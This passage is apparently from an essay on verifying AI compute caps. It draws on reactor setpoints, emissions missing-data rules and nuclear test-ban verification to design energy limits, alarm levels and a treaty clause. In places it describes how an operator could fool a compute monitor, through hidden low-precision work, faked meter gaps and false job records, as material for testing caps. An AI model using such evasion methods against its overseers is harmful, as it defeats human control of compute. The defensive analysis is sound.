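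The NRC's guidance on settings, Regulatory Guide 1.105, adds a step between the two. The *analytical limit* is the value at which the safety analysis assumes the shutdown begins. It leaves room for conditions to get worse during the few seconds the control rods take to drop into the core. The *setpoint* is the reading that actually triggers the shutdown. It has to be far enough below the analytical limit to cover the instrument's possible error, usually with 95% confidence that the allowance covers at least 95% of cases.

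In many large Westinghouse reactors, the analytical limit for high power is 118% of full power and the setpoint is 109%. The instruments in this case are detectors that count neutrons escaping from the core. The errors below are invented, but of a realistic size:

| Source of error | Percentage points of full power |
|---|---|
| Heat calculation used to calibrate the detectors | 2 |
| Uneven distribution of neutrons in the core | 5 |
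| Calibration of the electronics | 0.5 |
| Drift between calibrations | 1 |

If these errors are random and independent, they will rarely all reach their maximum in the same direction at once. Engineers therefore combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root:

√(2² + 5² + 0.5² + 1²) = 5.5

An error that always goes the same way gets no such discount. Cold water around the core, for instance, absorbs neutrons and makes the detectors read low. If that effect can reach 1 point, the highest acceptable setpoint is:

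118 − 5.5 − 1 = 111.5

A setpoint of 109% would leave another 2.5 points in reserve. Adding all the errors directly would give a total of 9.5 points and a maximum setpoint of 108.5%, so assuming the errors are independent raises the maximum setpoint by 3 points of power.

A compute monitor can't safely make that assumption, because an operator that wants to hide work can make all the errors favour it at once. The hidden-compute bound, β, already allows for this.

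### Byron and Braidwood

Most plants measure feedwater flow with a *venturi*, a narrow section of pipe where the pressure drop shows how fast the water is moving. Deposits build up in the venturi and make the flow look higher than it is, so operators run the reactor at less than its permitted power. An article in Nuclear Engineering International puts the loss at 0.5 to 3% of output. In 1999 Byron and Braidwood installed an ultrasonic meter called Crossflow to correct their venturi readings and recover the lost power.

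Signs of trouble appeared before Byron used the new readings. According to an inspection report, NRC (2005), tests showed that the correction would make Byron's reactors, particularly Unit 1, produce more electricity than Braidwood's similar ones, and would make several other instruments at Byron seem to read low. The company couldn't explain this and postponed the change. In May 2000, still without an explanation, it assumed that the new meters were right and started using them.

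The discrepancy didn't go away. In 2002 an internal review concluded that Unit 1 was within its limit, but also that the difference in output was probably related to the new meters. The NRC's inspectors weren't convinced and asked the agency's specialists to look into it. The company then installed another ultrasonic meter on the pipe that feeds all four steam generators of Unit 1. A first comparison in May 2003 looked acceptable, but a second in August showed that the four individual meters were reading too low. Both plants began to take the meters out of service.

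The company's first estimates of the error, given in NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 1, 2003* (2003), turned out to be too low for all four reactors. The final figures followed a February 2004 test in which engineers measured the flow independently with a radioactive tracer. The result closely matched the readings from the old venturis.

| Reactor | First estimate of excess power | Final figure for the peak |
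|---|---|---|
| Byron 1 | About 1.5% | 2.62% |
| Byron 2 | About 0.6% | 1.88% |
| Braidwood 1 | None | 1.07% |
| Braidwood 2 | Up to 0.8% | 1.21% |

At its peak, Byron 1 was producing 94 megawatts more heat than its licence allowed, which exceeded the traditional 2% allowance and was about five times the 0.5% error that the meter was supposed to achieve. The NRC had accepted the 0.5% figure in general terms in 2000. But according to NRC's *Morning Report for March 4, 2004* (2004), the agency had not reviewed the use of the meters to recover lost power, and 17 of the 30 American reactors with Crossflow meters used them for that purpose.

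The meter times how long swirls in the water take to travel between two ultrasonic beams. King (2006), in *Leading Edge Flow Measurement (LEFM) OpE search info*, passed on bulletins from Westinghouse, which sold the meter. The bulletins trace the error to noise from nearby equipment, which could make the measured time too long or too short. When the time was too long, the meter understated the flow, and the reactor could exceed its limit while its instruments showed 100%.

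The NRC found that the fuel tubes had not degraded, rated the Byron violation as having very low safety significance and issued no formal citation. It said the excess at Braidwood 1 was within what the accident analysis had assumed. That margin covered the excess, although it had not been designed for a faulty ultrasonic meter. Other plants were also affected. NRC's *Ultrasonic Flow Meter (UFM) Assessment*, a staff note from 2007, reports that six nuclear plants exceeded their limits because of Crossflow and describes plans to withdraw approval of the meter.

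For a compute cap, the most useful lesson is probably to use cross-checks that don't depend on the meter being checked. Electricity output exposed the problem at Byron because it didn't depend on the suspect meter. The neutron detectors would have been less help, since plants regularly adjust them to agree with the heat calculation, and a low flow reading makes both wrong. Giving the operator the benefit of the doubt let the Byron reactors run on bad readings for more than three years. The company was more cautious with the tracer results. *Synopsis of PORC Review of FW Tracer Test Results*, an internal summary, records that engineers held a Unit 1 reactor to 99.3% of full power until they had resolved a small difference between the tracer and venturi readings.

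The method of leaving a margin also applies to compute caps, but a reactor's margin can be small because its conversion factor is stable. The plant's manager can't change how much energy it takes to boil a kilogram of water, so a 2% allowance reduces the plant's output by only about 2%. The energy per operation on an A100 can vary 25-fold, and the operator controls much of that variation. A monitor with only an electricity meter would have to assume the lowest energy per operation. An honest operator whose work needed the most energy per operation could then do only 4% of the computation the cap was meant to allow.

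The NRC licenses the Byron plant and its operators, keeps its own inspectors on site and can order a shutdown. Even with that access, and with nobody at the plant trying to falsify the meter's readings, it took years to establish an error of under 3%.

### Missing hours at power plants

The US Acid Rain Program requires power plants to hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit in a year. Under 40 CFR Part 75, a typical coal-fired plant measures the concentration of the gas in its chimney and the total flow of exhaust, and combines them every hour:

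pounds of SO₂ per hour = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × parts per million × cubic feet of exhaust per hour

At a concentration of 200 parts per million and a gas flow of 60 million cubic feet an hour, a plant emits about 1,990 pounds an hour, or nearly one US ton.

Monitors break down and need calibration, so some hours have no valid reading. If the plant could count those hours as zero, it would save money whenever a monitor failed, so Part 75 fills the gap with a substitute value. The value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's *availability*, the share of the last 8,760 operating hours with valid data.

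Suppose the concentration monitor at this plant fails for 30 hours while the flow monitor keeps working. The readings just before and after the gap are both 200 parts per million. The percentiles and maximum in the table come from the last 720 hours of valid data, and all the concentrations are invented:

| Availability | Substitute for a 30-hour gap | Parts per million | Tons charged |
|---|---|---|---|
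| 95% or more | 90th percentile, or the average of the hours before and after if higher | 260 | 39 |
| 90 to 95% | 95th percentile, or the same average if higher | 290 | 43 |
| 80 to 90% | Highest recent reading | 420 | 63 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | 2,000 | 299 |

If the true concentration stayed at 200, the plant emitted about 30 tons. It pays for 39 tons if its monitor is reliable, and for ten times its real emissions if the monitor is very unreliable. The plant therefore has a reason to buy good monitors, repair them quickly and perhaps keep a spare, and the regulator doesn't have to find out whether a failure was an accident.

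The rules treat bias similarly. Testers regularly compare each monitor with a reference method. If the monitor reads significantly low, the plant has to multiply its later readings by a correction factor, but it gets no correction if the monitor reads high.

The rules are easiest to exploit during short gaps in the data. If a monitor has been available at least 95% of the time, the plant only has to fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours before and after. A dishonest plant could turn off its scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide, and make the monitor fail at the same time. Part 75 therefore requires records showing that the scrubber worked properly throughout the gap. Without them, the plant has to fill the gap with the highest concentration it could produce.

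The size of the penalty also depends on the price of an allowance. Acid Rain allowances, which each cover one ton, have sold for less than a dollar at government auctions in recent years because other rules have pushed emissions far below the cap. At that price, a charge for an extra 260 tons amounts to less than $260.

Filling gaps with unfavourable values suits a compute cap well, particularly for electricity meters, where the transformers' rating gives a natural maximum. But a gap that is harmless in an annual pollution total can matter a great deal in a search for one secret training run. A monitor with 95% availability may miss 438 hours in a year, during which the hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If the compute assumed for those hours were lower than the amount the site could perform,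 an operator might willingly accept the gap.

A value substituted for missing data also needs a believable upper bound. The sulphur in a plant's coal limits how much sulphur dioxide its chimney can emit. A monitor can find a similar bound for a missing meter reading, but if the record of what the chips were doing is missing, the only safe assumption may be that all of that activity was forbidden.

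### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974. From 31 March 1976, it banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT. To check compliance, each side relied on its own means of observation, in practice seismometers outside the other's territory.

A larger explosion produces stronger seismic waves, so an analyst can estimate the yield from the magnitude. The relationship depends on the rock. Seismologists have used these formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites:

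Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the seismic waves' energy, while the rock under Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well. A 150-kiloton explosion therefore has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Semipalatinsk explosion would estimate 470 kilotons, about three times the true yield.

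American analysts knew about this difference and corrected for it, but they disagreed about the size of the correction. An error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36%, enough to make a legal test of 150 kilotons look like an illegal one of 204. Averaging many tests wouldn't remove this error, because it shifts the estimates for all explosions at the same site in the same direction.

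The estimates also had random error. In the 1980s American officials commonly described the uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been between 75 and 300. If a state carried out ten tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit and the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about half the tests would appear to exceed the limit. There would be a 74% chance that at least one would appear to exceed 225 kilotons. With an uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, that chance would fall to about 1%.

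In 1974 the negotiators had anticipated both problems. Under the treaty's first protocol, each side was to describe the geology of its test sites and give the exact yields of two past tests in each distinct area, so that the other side could calibrate its formula. But the exchange was to take place on ratification, which the US Senate didn't approve until 1990. Until then, each side followed the limit without the data to check the other's compliance properly. The two governments also had an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since designers can't predict a weapon's yield exactly.

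In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit, but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union made similar accusations against the United States. Many seismologists thought the American government was correcting too little for geology. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit.

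The solution was to measure much closer to the explosion. In the American method, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. The speed of the shock wave gives the yield, to within about 30% according to American officials. In 1988 each country let the other try its equipment at a test, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site and take rock samples for those above 35.

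The treaty came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test seven weeks earlier, so American teams never used the new rights on a Soviet weapon.

Calibration is the method that carries over most directly to AI caps. Setting off an explosion of known yield at a test site replaced a disputed conversion factor with a measured one, and re-execution is meant to do the same for a chip. The history also shows the risk of signing a cap before exchanging the data needed to check it. START avoided that sort of dispute by fixing its warhead numbers in advance.

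The rock at a test site doesn't change in response to a treaty, so once the Americans had calibrated Semipalatinsk, the result remained useful for later tests there. A state could muffle a small explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern, but this was hardly practical at 150 kilotons. A data-centre operator, by contrast, can change its conversion factor with a software update, so a calibration may be out of date within hours.

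An operator can also divide its work in a way that a bomb designer can't. Two 75-kiloton explosions don't test a 150-kiloton weapon, but two computing sites might each do half of a training run. Tolerating one or two slight breaches a year did little harm under the test treaty, because a state gained little from a slightly larger test. Under a ban on training runs above a certain size, a single breach could give the operator everything it wanted.

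### Hidden sites and political will

Hidden sites were not a major problem for any of these regimes, because a 3,600-megawatt reactor, a coal plant and a 150-kiloton explosion are all hard to hide. A few thousand chips in a warehouse are much easier to hide, and even a perfect conversion factor would not help the monitoring party find them.

Nuclear non-proliferation is closer to compute in this respect. Baker (2023) finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an early inspection system, which concentrated on declared nuclear facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest systems, including the network of about 300 stations that monitors for nuclear tests. However, that network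 supports a complete ban, so analysts mainly have to establish that an explosion was nuclear, rather than whether its yield was 140 or 160 kilotons.

Baker also expects states to accept less expense and intrusion for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least while they consider AI a lower priority. That may change, and nuclear verification didn't start out strong either. The United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of their intermediate-range missiles before allowing inspections of their more important long-range missiles.

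## Writing a cap that can be measured

The drafter of a compute cap can avoid disputes like those over the 150-kiloton limit by settling the conversion factor before anyone signs. Each decision limits the ones after it, so the order matters:

1. State the target quantity and its limit, L.
2. Name the monitor, and list what it may enter, install and inspect.
3. Choose a measured quantity that this monitor can read for itself.
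4. Find the value of the conversion factor at which an operator would get the most computation out of each measured unit.
5. Set the measured limit so that the operator stays within L even at that value.
6. Fix the period over which the limit applies.
7. Fix the reading that raises an alarm, and what happens next.
8. Decide how to count hours that have no valid data.
9. Set a date for measuring the conversion factor again.

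### Target, monitor and measured quantity

A cap can target a quantity that nobody can measure, as long as compliance is tested another way. The essay Keep the Future Human calls for hard global limits on AI computation, and argues that they must be as unambiguous as possible to be verifiable. Its *Appendixes* define the compute behind a model's output by tracing the computations that could have changed that output. This careful definition is probably closer to the real concern than any meter reading, but a monitor would need the model's complete history to apply it. A treaty that used it would therefore also need a limit on something the monitor can measure.

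The drafter should also allow for an operator that splits a forbidden run, for example by doing half at a declared site and half at a secret one. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the overall one. For an L of 10²⁴ operations, the monitor would then have to rule out 5 × 10²³ at declared sites and the same amount elsewhere.

The drafter needs to choose the monitor before choosing the quantity to measure, because the monitor determines what can be measured. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, which they think is probably necessary for checking how operators use them. If a state will accept only satellite observation, the drafter is better off capping the number of large data centres than the number of operations.

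The measured quantity has to differ between what the rule allows and what it forbids. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a case from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with neutron detectors because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. According to the paper, arms-control verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. Electricity use can be measured this way, but the same reading can come from permitted or forbidden work.

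A cap on how much computing power an operator owns takes much less information to check than a cap on operations. Baker and colleagues note that, for an ownership cap, the monitor only has to make sure that there are no undeclared clusters. It doesn't need to know what the chips did. A drafter who could accept an ownership cap therefore has good reason to prefer it.

### An energy cap for 10²⁴ operations

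Suppose that L is 10²⁴ operations, the site has only A100s, and the monitor has a sealed meter on the feed to the computing hall. Leaving out cooling and other overhead, the safe limit is:

energy limit = L × lowest energy per operation

In the tests by Kimpson and colleagues, 16-bit work on an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. If the monitor can confirm that everything on the site ran in 16-bit format, the calculation is:

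10²⁴ × 1.10 × 10⁻¹² joules = 1.10 × 10¹² joules ≈ 306 megawatt-hours

An operator whose work needs 1.10 picojoules per operation can perform the full 10²⁴ operations. One whose work needs 2.19 picojoules per operation runs out of electricity after 5.0 × 10²³ operations, half of L. It would need 608 megawatt-hours to reach L, so its margin is 302 megawatt-hours.

If the limit were set from the middle of the range, at about 457 megawatt-hours, an operator that used only 1.10 picojoules per operation could perform 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations without exceeding it.

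If the monitor can't confirm the number format, the range widens to between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules, and the limit has to fall:

| What the monitor has confirmed | Lowest energy per operation | Energy limit | What the costliest honest work gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work ran in 16-bit format | 1.10 picojoules | 306 MWh | 50% of L, at 2.19 picojoules |
| Nothing about the format | 0.786 picojoules | 218 MWh | 4% of L, at 19.5 picojoules |

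The margin allows for the monitor's uncertainty, but it also reduces how much computing honest operators can do. An operator doing 16-bit work at 2.19 picojoules per operation gets 3.6 × 10²³ operations under the lower limit and 40% more under the higher one, so it has reason to help the monitor confirm the format. A treaty could use this incentive by setting a low limit for operators that prove nothing and a higher one for those that open their records, much as the NRC let reactors with better flow meters run closer to their ceiling.

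More evidence would let an operator get even closer to L. If re-execution at a known clock speed showed that an operator's work needed 2.19 ± 0.05 picojoules per operation, the limit could rise to 594 megawatt-hours, which would allow that operator 98% of L. But the higher limit is safe only if the operator ran nothing else. An operator that secretly switched to 8-bit work at 0.786 picojoules per operation could perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations with the same electricity.

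A more accurate meter would hardly help, because an error of 0.8% takes only 2 or 3 megawatt-hours off the 306. Overhead matters more. If the meter also covers cooling, the monitor has to assume that all the electricity could have gone to the chips, so an honest operator that used 20% of its electricity for cooling would get 40% of L instead of 50%.

The 218-megawatt-hour limit is also less safe than it looks, because the tests barely varied the clock speed. An operator that lowered the voltage by 10% would cut the switching energy by about 19%, and the limit would have to fall to roughly 177 megawatt-hours.

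A cap could instead limit the number of chips. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at the published peak speed, 203 A100s fall just short of 10²⁴ operations in a quarter. An operator limited to 203 chips and doing 16-bit work at 40% utilisation gets 20% of L. With 218 megawatt-hours it gets 36 to 71%, so the energy cap is more generous in this example. But the chip cap relies on a published maximum speed, which is firmer evidence than the minimum from one set of tests used for the energy cap. A drafter should make this comparison for every quantity the monitor can measure.

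### Hidden work grows with the site

At a site with confirmed declarations, the drafter also needs an estimate of how much undeclared work could go unnoticed. The hidden-compute bound, β, gives it as a fraction of the site's capacity:

hidden operations = β × chips × peak operations per second × seconds

Ten thousand A100s have a 16-bit capacity of about 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. The table uses three values of β. The value 0.34 depends on re-execution at a known clock speed, and the value 0.059 depends on that and on assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead.

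| β | Hidden in 30 days | Hidden in a year | Time until 10²⁴ could be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 3 days |
| 0.34 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11 days |
| 0.059 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 63 days |

These totals treat the site as 10,000 separate A100s. Kimpson and colleagues give no bound for more than one chip, so the totals only illustrate the scale of the problem.

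At 5.9%, the site could hide 4.8 × 10²³ operations a month, about half the limit of 10²⁴, so it passes a monthly check. Over a year, the hidden operations could add up to 5.8 × 10²⁴, nearly six times the limit, even if the site is checked every month. A site with 100,000 A100s could hide 4.8 × 10²⁴ in the first month.

It is therefore better to start from L and calculate the largest β that the rule can tolerate:

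largest tolerable β = L ÷ (chips × peak operations per second × seconds)

For 10,000 A100s, the result is 0.12 over 30 days and 0.010 over a year. For 100,000 A100s over a year, it is 0.001. Both yearly results are below 0.030, the lowest value that Kimpson and colleagues calculated with every assumption in the monitor's favour and a trusted reading of the overhead. A power reading therefore can't support the yearly limit at either site, and the drafter should know this before negotiating over meters.

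The rule should state the permitted residual as a number of operations and carry it forward from one period to the next. A percentage would let the operator hide more work as it bought more chips. Wiping the servers' memory between periods might also help, because a secret run would have to start again each time unless the operator had saved a copy of the model elsewhere.

### Periods, gaps and recalibration

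If a cap applies to fixed calendar quarters, an operator with an allowance of L per quarter can use one full allowance in the last weeks of March and the next in the first weeks of April, completing a single run of 2L. Applying the limit to any 90 consecutive days prevents this.

A quarterly limit still doesn't cap a training run that lasts longer than a quarter. To hold each run at one site to 10²⁴ operations, the limit has to cover a period as long as the longest run anyone would attempt. At the limits set by MIRI's draft treaty, 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach that number, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long for a run. Spread over 730 days, 218 megawatt-hours is an average of about 12 kilowatts, enough to run around 30 A100s at full power, which is on the same order as MIRI's 16 H100s. A plain energy cap this strict only suits very small sites, and anything larger needs confirmed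 declarations.

The monitor also has to read its instruments much more often than once per period. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 A100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about nine days. A monitor that read the meters once a quarter might not find out until 80 days after the run had finished. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting violations several times faster usually costs several times as much, and there is little point in saving hours if the parties then need days to discuss what to do. Interrupting a run at this site would require readings at least about once a week and a response within a day or two.

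A missing reading should count as the most the site could have used, as in the emissions rules for power plants. For electricity, that is the transformers' rated capacity. If a hall with a 500-kilowatt supply loses its meter for 12 hours, the monitor adds 6 megawatt-hours to the total, about 2% of a 306-megawatt-hour limit. An operator then gains nothing by hiding a day's readings, and losing them by accident is only a nuisance. If the records of what the chips did are missing, the monitor could count all the work done in that period towards the residual.

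The conversion factor and L go out of date for different reasons, so each needs its own review. The conversion factor changes with hardware and software. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of NVIDIA's Rubin CPX platform, which divides the work of each request between two sets of chips, one for the phase that needs memory and one for the phase that needs arithmetic. This raises utilisation without changing any chip's peak speed, so an inspector who checked the specifications would see no difference, but a limit based on last year's typical utilisation would be too loose. The monitor should remeasure the factor at least once a year, and before an operator installs a new type of chip.

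L goes out of date because developers learn to do more with each operation. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect roughly one to two years after the proposal. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would by then achieve what took 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the proposal was written. MIRI's text allows the parties to change the thresholds. MIRI also invites exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and each exception would need a test that the monitor can apply.

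A review date is of limited use if the parties can't agree on a new cap when the date arrives. If the old cap stays in force by default, the side that wants more computing has a reason to delay, and if the cap falls automatically, the other side does. Freezing the installation of new chips until the parties agree might be a reasonable compromise, because existing sites could keep running and neither side would get what it wanted by waiting.

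### False alarms and missed violations

Engineers who test products against a limit have well-developed methods for handling measurement error. ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide, distinguishes the risk of accepting an item that breaks the limit from the risk of rejecting one that meets it. Under a compute cap, the first is a missed violation and the second is a false accusation. An appendix to UKAS's *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, covers the problem with rules that ignore measurement uncertainty. Under such a rule, about half the sites exactly at the cap would appear to break it, as with nuclear tests of exactly 150 kilotons.

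An alarm level can account for random errors, but not for the energy per operation, because the operator influences it. The margin should therefore include the energy per operation at its worst value.

For the random part, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives the chance of missing a violation when the errors follow a bell curve:

chance of a miss = Φ(a − size of the violation ÷ standard error)

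Here a is the alarm level in standard errors, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a monitor audits 50 sites every quarter and estimates the unexplained operations at each. The violation it wants to find is 10²⁴ operations:

| Standard error of the estimate | Alarm level | False alarms per year, from 200 audits | Chance of missing the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
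| 4 × 10²³ | 6.6 × 10²³ | 10 | 20% |
| 4 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 | 72% |
| 2 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 | 0.04% |
| 2 × 10²³ | 6.2 × 10²³ | 0.2 | 3% |

With the less precise estimate, the monitor must either accept ten false alarms a year or miss most violations. Halving the error gives it a 97% chance of catching a violation, with one false alarm every five years.

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), a paper on sensors that look for damage in structures, states that inspection methods can be compared only at the same false alarm rate. When a supplier claims that its instrument detects 98% of hidden training runs, the drafter should ask how often it wrongly flags an honest operator.

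The parties should also fix the alarm level before they see any readings. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests for AI models, notes that choosing among several tests or thresholds after seeing the results raises the real error rate. If an analyst could pick from ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one wrongly flags an honest operator.

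### After the alarm

In their survey of ways to find hidden data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after detection. A treaty has to be more specific about this, because if the only possible response to an alarm is to withdraw from the agreement, the parties will tend to ignore alarms.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps that become more costly as doubt persists. The monitor first asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts, which arms-control scholars have found useful. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the monitor investigates that site more closely, for instance by re-executing a larger sample of its work. International nuclear inspectors do something similar when they recount everything in a facility. A recount is slow and expensive, which encourages operators to keep records good enough to avoid one.

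After that, the monitor could ask for access it wouldn't normally have, and eventually read the operator's code. In an emergency it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that an operator can't build up a large violation from many small doubtful ones.

A monitor can use a sensitive alarm, despite the false alarms it raises, if follow-up checks are easy. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes checking satellites for nuclear weapons by irradiating them and looking for signs of fission. Its test would wrongly flag one harmless satellite in a thousand, or at most about ten in all, and each would be inspected again from closer up or with a higher dose. A compute monitor could likewise accept ten false alarms a year if it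 could resolve each one with a one-day visit.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting states request surprise inspections of a facility they suspect of exceeding a compute threshold, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can for chemical sites. The parties could then act on evidence that doesn't come from meters, such as a whistleblower's report or a satellite image.

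The text should also say who is responsible when a customer breaks the cap on a cloud provider's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the provider to report violations on its own machines. The provider would then come under suspicion itself unless it reported the violation and identified the customer as responsible.

### Trying to beat the cap before adopting it

A small experiment by Kimpson and colleagues shows why a cap needs to be tested against deliberate cheating. They gave an A100 a fixed block of declared 16-bit work in a ten-second period. In the honest run, the chip did the work on data that took a lot of energy to process, then sat idle. In the cheating run, it did the same number of operations on data that took little energy to process, and spent part of the remaining time on hidden 8-bit work. They set the alarm three standard deviations above the average energy of the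 honest run.

With declared work at 10% of capacity, the honest run used an average of 1,291 joules and the cheating run used 1,279, even though the cheating run included hidden work equal to 19% of the chip's capacity. A lower alarm level would not have caught the cheating run, because it used less energy than the honest one. When the declared work rose to 21.6% of capacity, the hidden work reached 41%.

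At that utilisation, the formula for β allows up to 72%. The attack therefore used little more than half of what a monitor can't exclude by this calculation, even though the attackers fully understood the meter's weakness. Drafters should set limits from the calculated bound and use trials to look for mistakes in it, such as an unmeasured number format.

A useful trial would give an independent team several months, control of the clock speeds and the task of exceeding L without setting off an alarm. The team should also try less technical routes, including a second power feed, a faked meter failure and a false entry in the job records. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and public contests. They find that existing incentives in hardware security are weak, because companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical ones. A state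 that wanted to train a secret model would spend far more than that on finding a flaw, so a prize of that size would not show whether the cap could withstand a state's efforts.

### Faults to look for in a draft

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The only limit is on a quantity the monitor can't read | The monitor's reports repeat the operator's figures | Add a limit on a measured quantity |
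| The conversion uses a typical value | Operators exceed L while their readings stay within the limit | Use the value that allows the most computation |
| The worst value comes from tests of honest work | A hostile trial beats the cap quickly | Test all formats, clock speeds and kinds of data the operator can choose |
| The permitted residual is a percentage | Permitted hidden work grows when the site does | State it in operations and carry it forward |
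| The limit restarts on fixed dates | Computing peaks just before and after each date | Apply it to any period of the chosen length |
| Missing data count as zero or as an average | Meters fail at convenient times | Count the most the site could have used |
| The parties choose the alarm level after seeing the data | Every dispute begins with an argument about statistics | Write the level into the agreement |
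| An alarm has no set consequence | Accusations continue for years | Set steps with deadlines |
| The numbers have no review date | New chips run under old conversion factors | Set a date, and a default if the parties miss it |

### A clause and its replacement

An early draft might read as follows:

> No operator shall use more than 10²⁴ operations to train an AI model. Each operator shall report its training compute once a year, using its best estimate.

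Nobody outside the company could check this. The clause doesn't define an operation or say whether repeated work counts, and it names no monitor. The only evidence comes from the operator, possibly months after the run. For a small operator that uses only A100s, a drafter could replace it with this:

> 1. This article is intended to keep every training run below 10²⁴ executed operations, counting repeated work and operations in any number format.
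> 2. The Agency shall install and seal its own electricity meters on every feed to the operator's computing halls. Its inspectors may enter at any time to examine the feeds, generators, batteries and chips.
> 3. The operator shall use only A100 chips. Its halls together shall use no more than 218 megawatt-hours in any 730 consecutive days.
> 4. The Agency shall read the meters every week and open an inquiry if the 730-day total reaches 216 megawatt-hours.
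> 5. The Agency shall count each hour without a valid reading at the full rated capacity of the transformers that supply the hall.
> 6. The operator shall explain an alarm within two days. If the Agency rejects the explanation, inspectors shall visit within five days, and the operator shall keep its chips switched off until they finish.
> 7. The parties shall remeasure the lowest energy per operation every year, and before permitting another type of chip. If they miss the date, the operator shall install no chips until they agree.

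The operator no longer has to declare anything about its work, and the Agency can check every number in paragraphs 3 to 5 with its own instruments. The gap between 216 and 218 megawatt-hours covers a meter error of 0.8%. The 218 figure is provisional until tests cover other clock speeds and 4-bit arithmetic. To allow for an undeclared site as well, the drafter could halve L, which would halve the limit to 109 megawatt-hours.

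This clause would shut down most data centres. An operator with 10,000 A100s would need a separate article, under which the monitor confirmed how at least 99.5% of the chips' capacity was used over the same 730 days.
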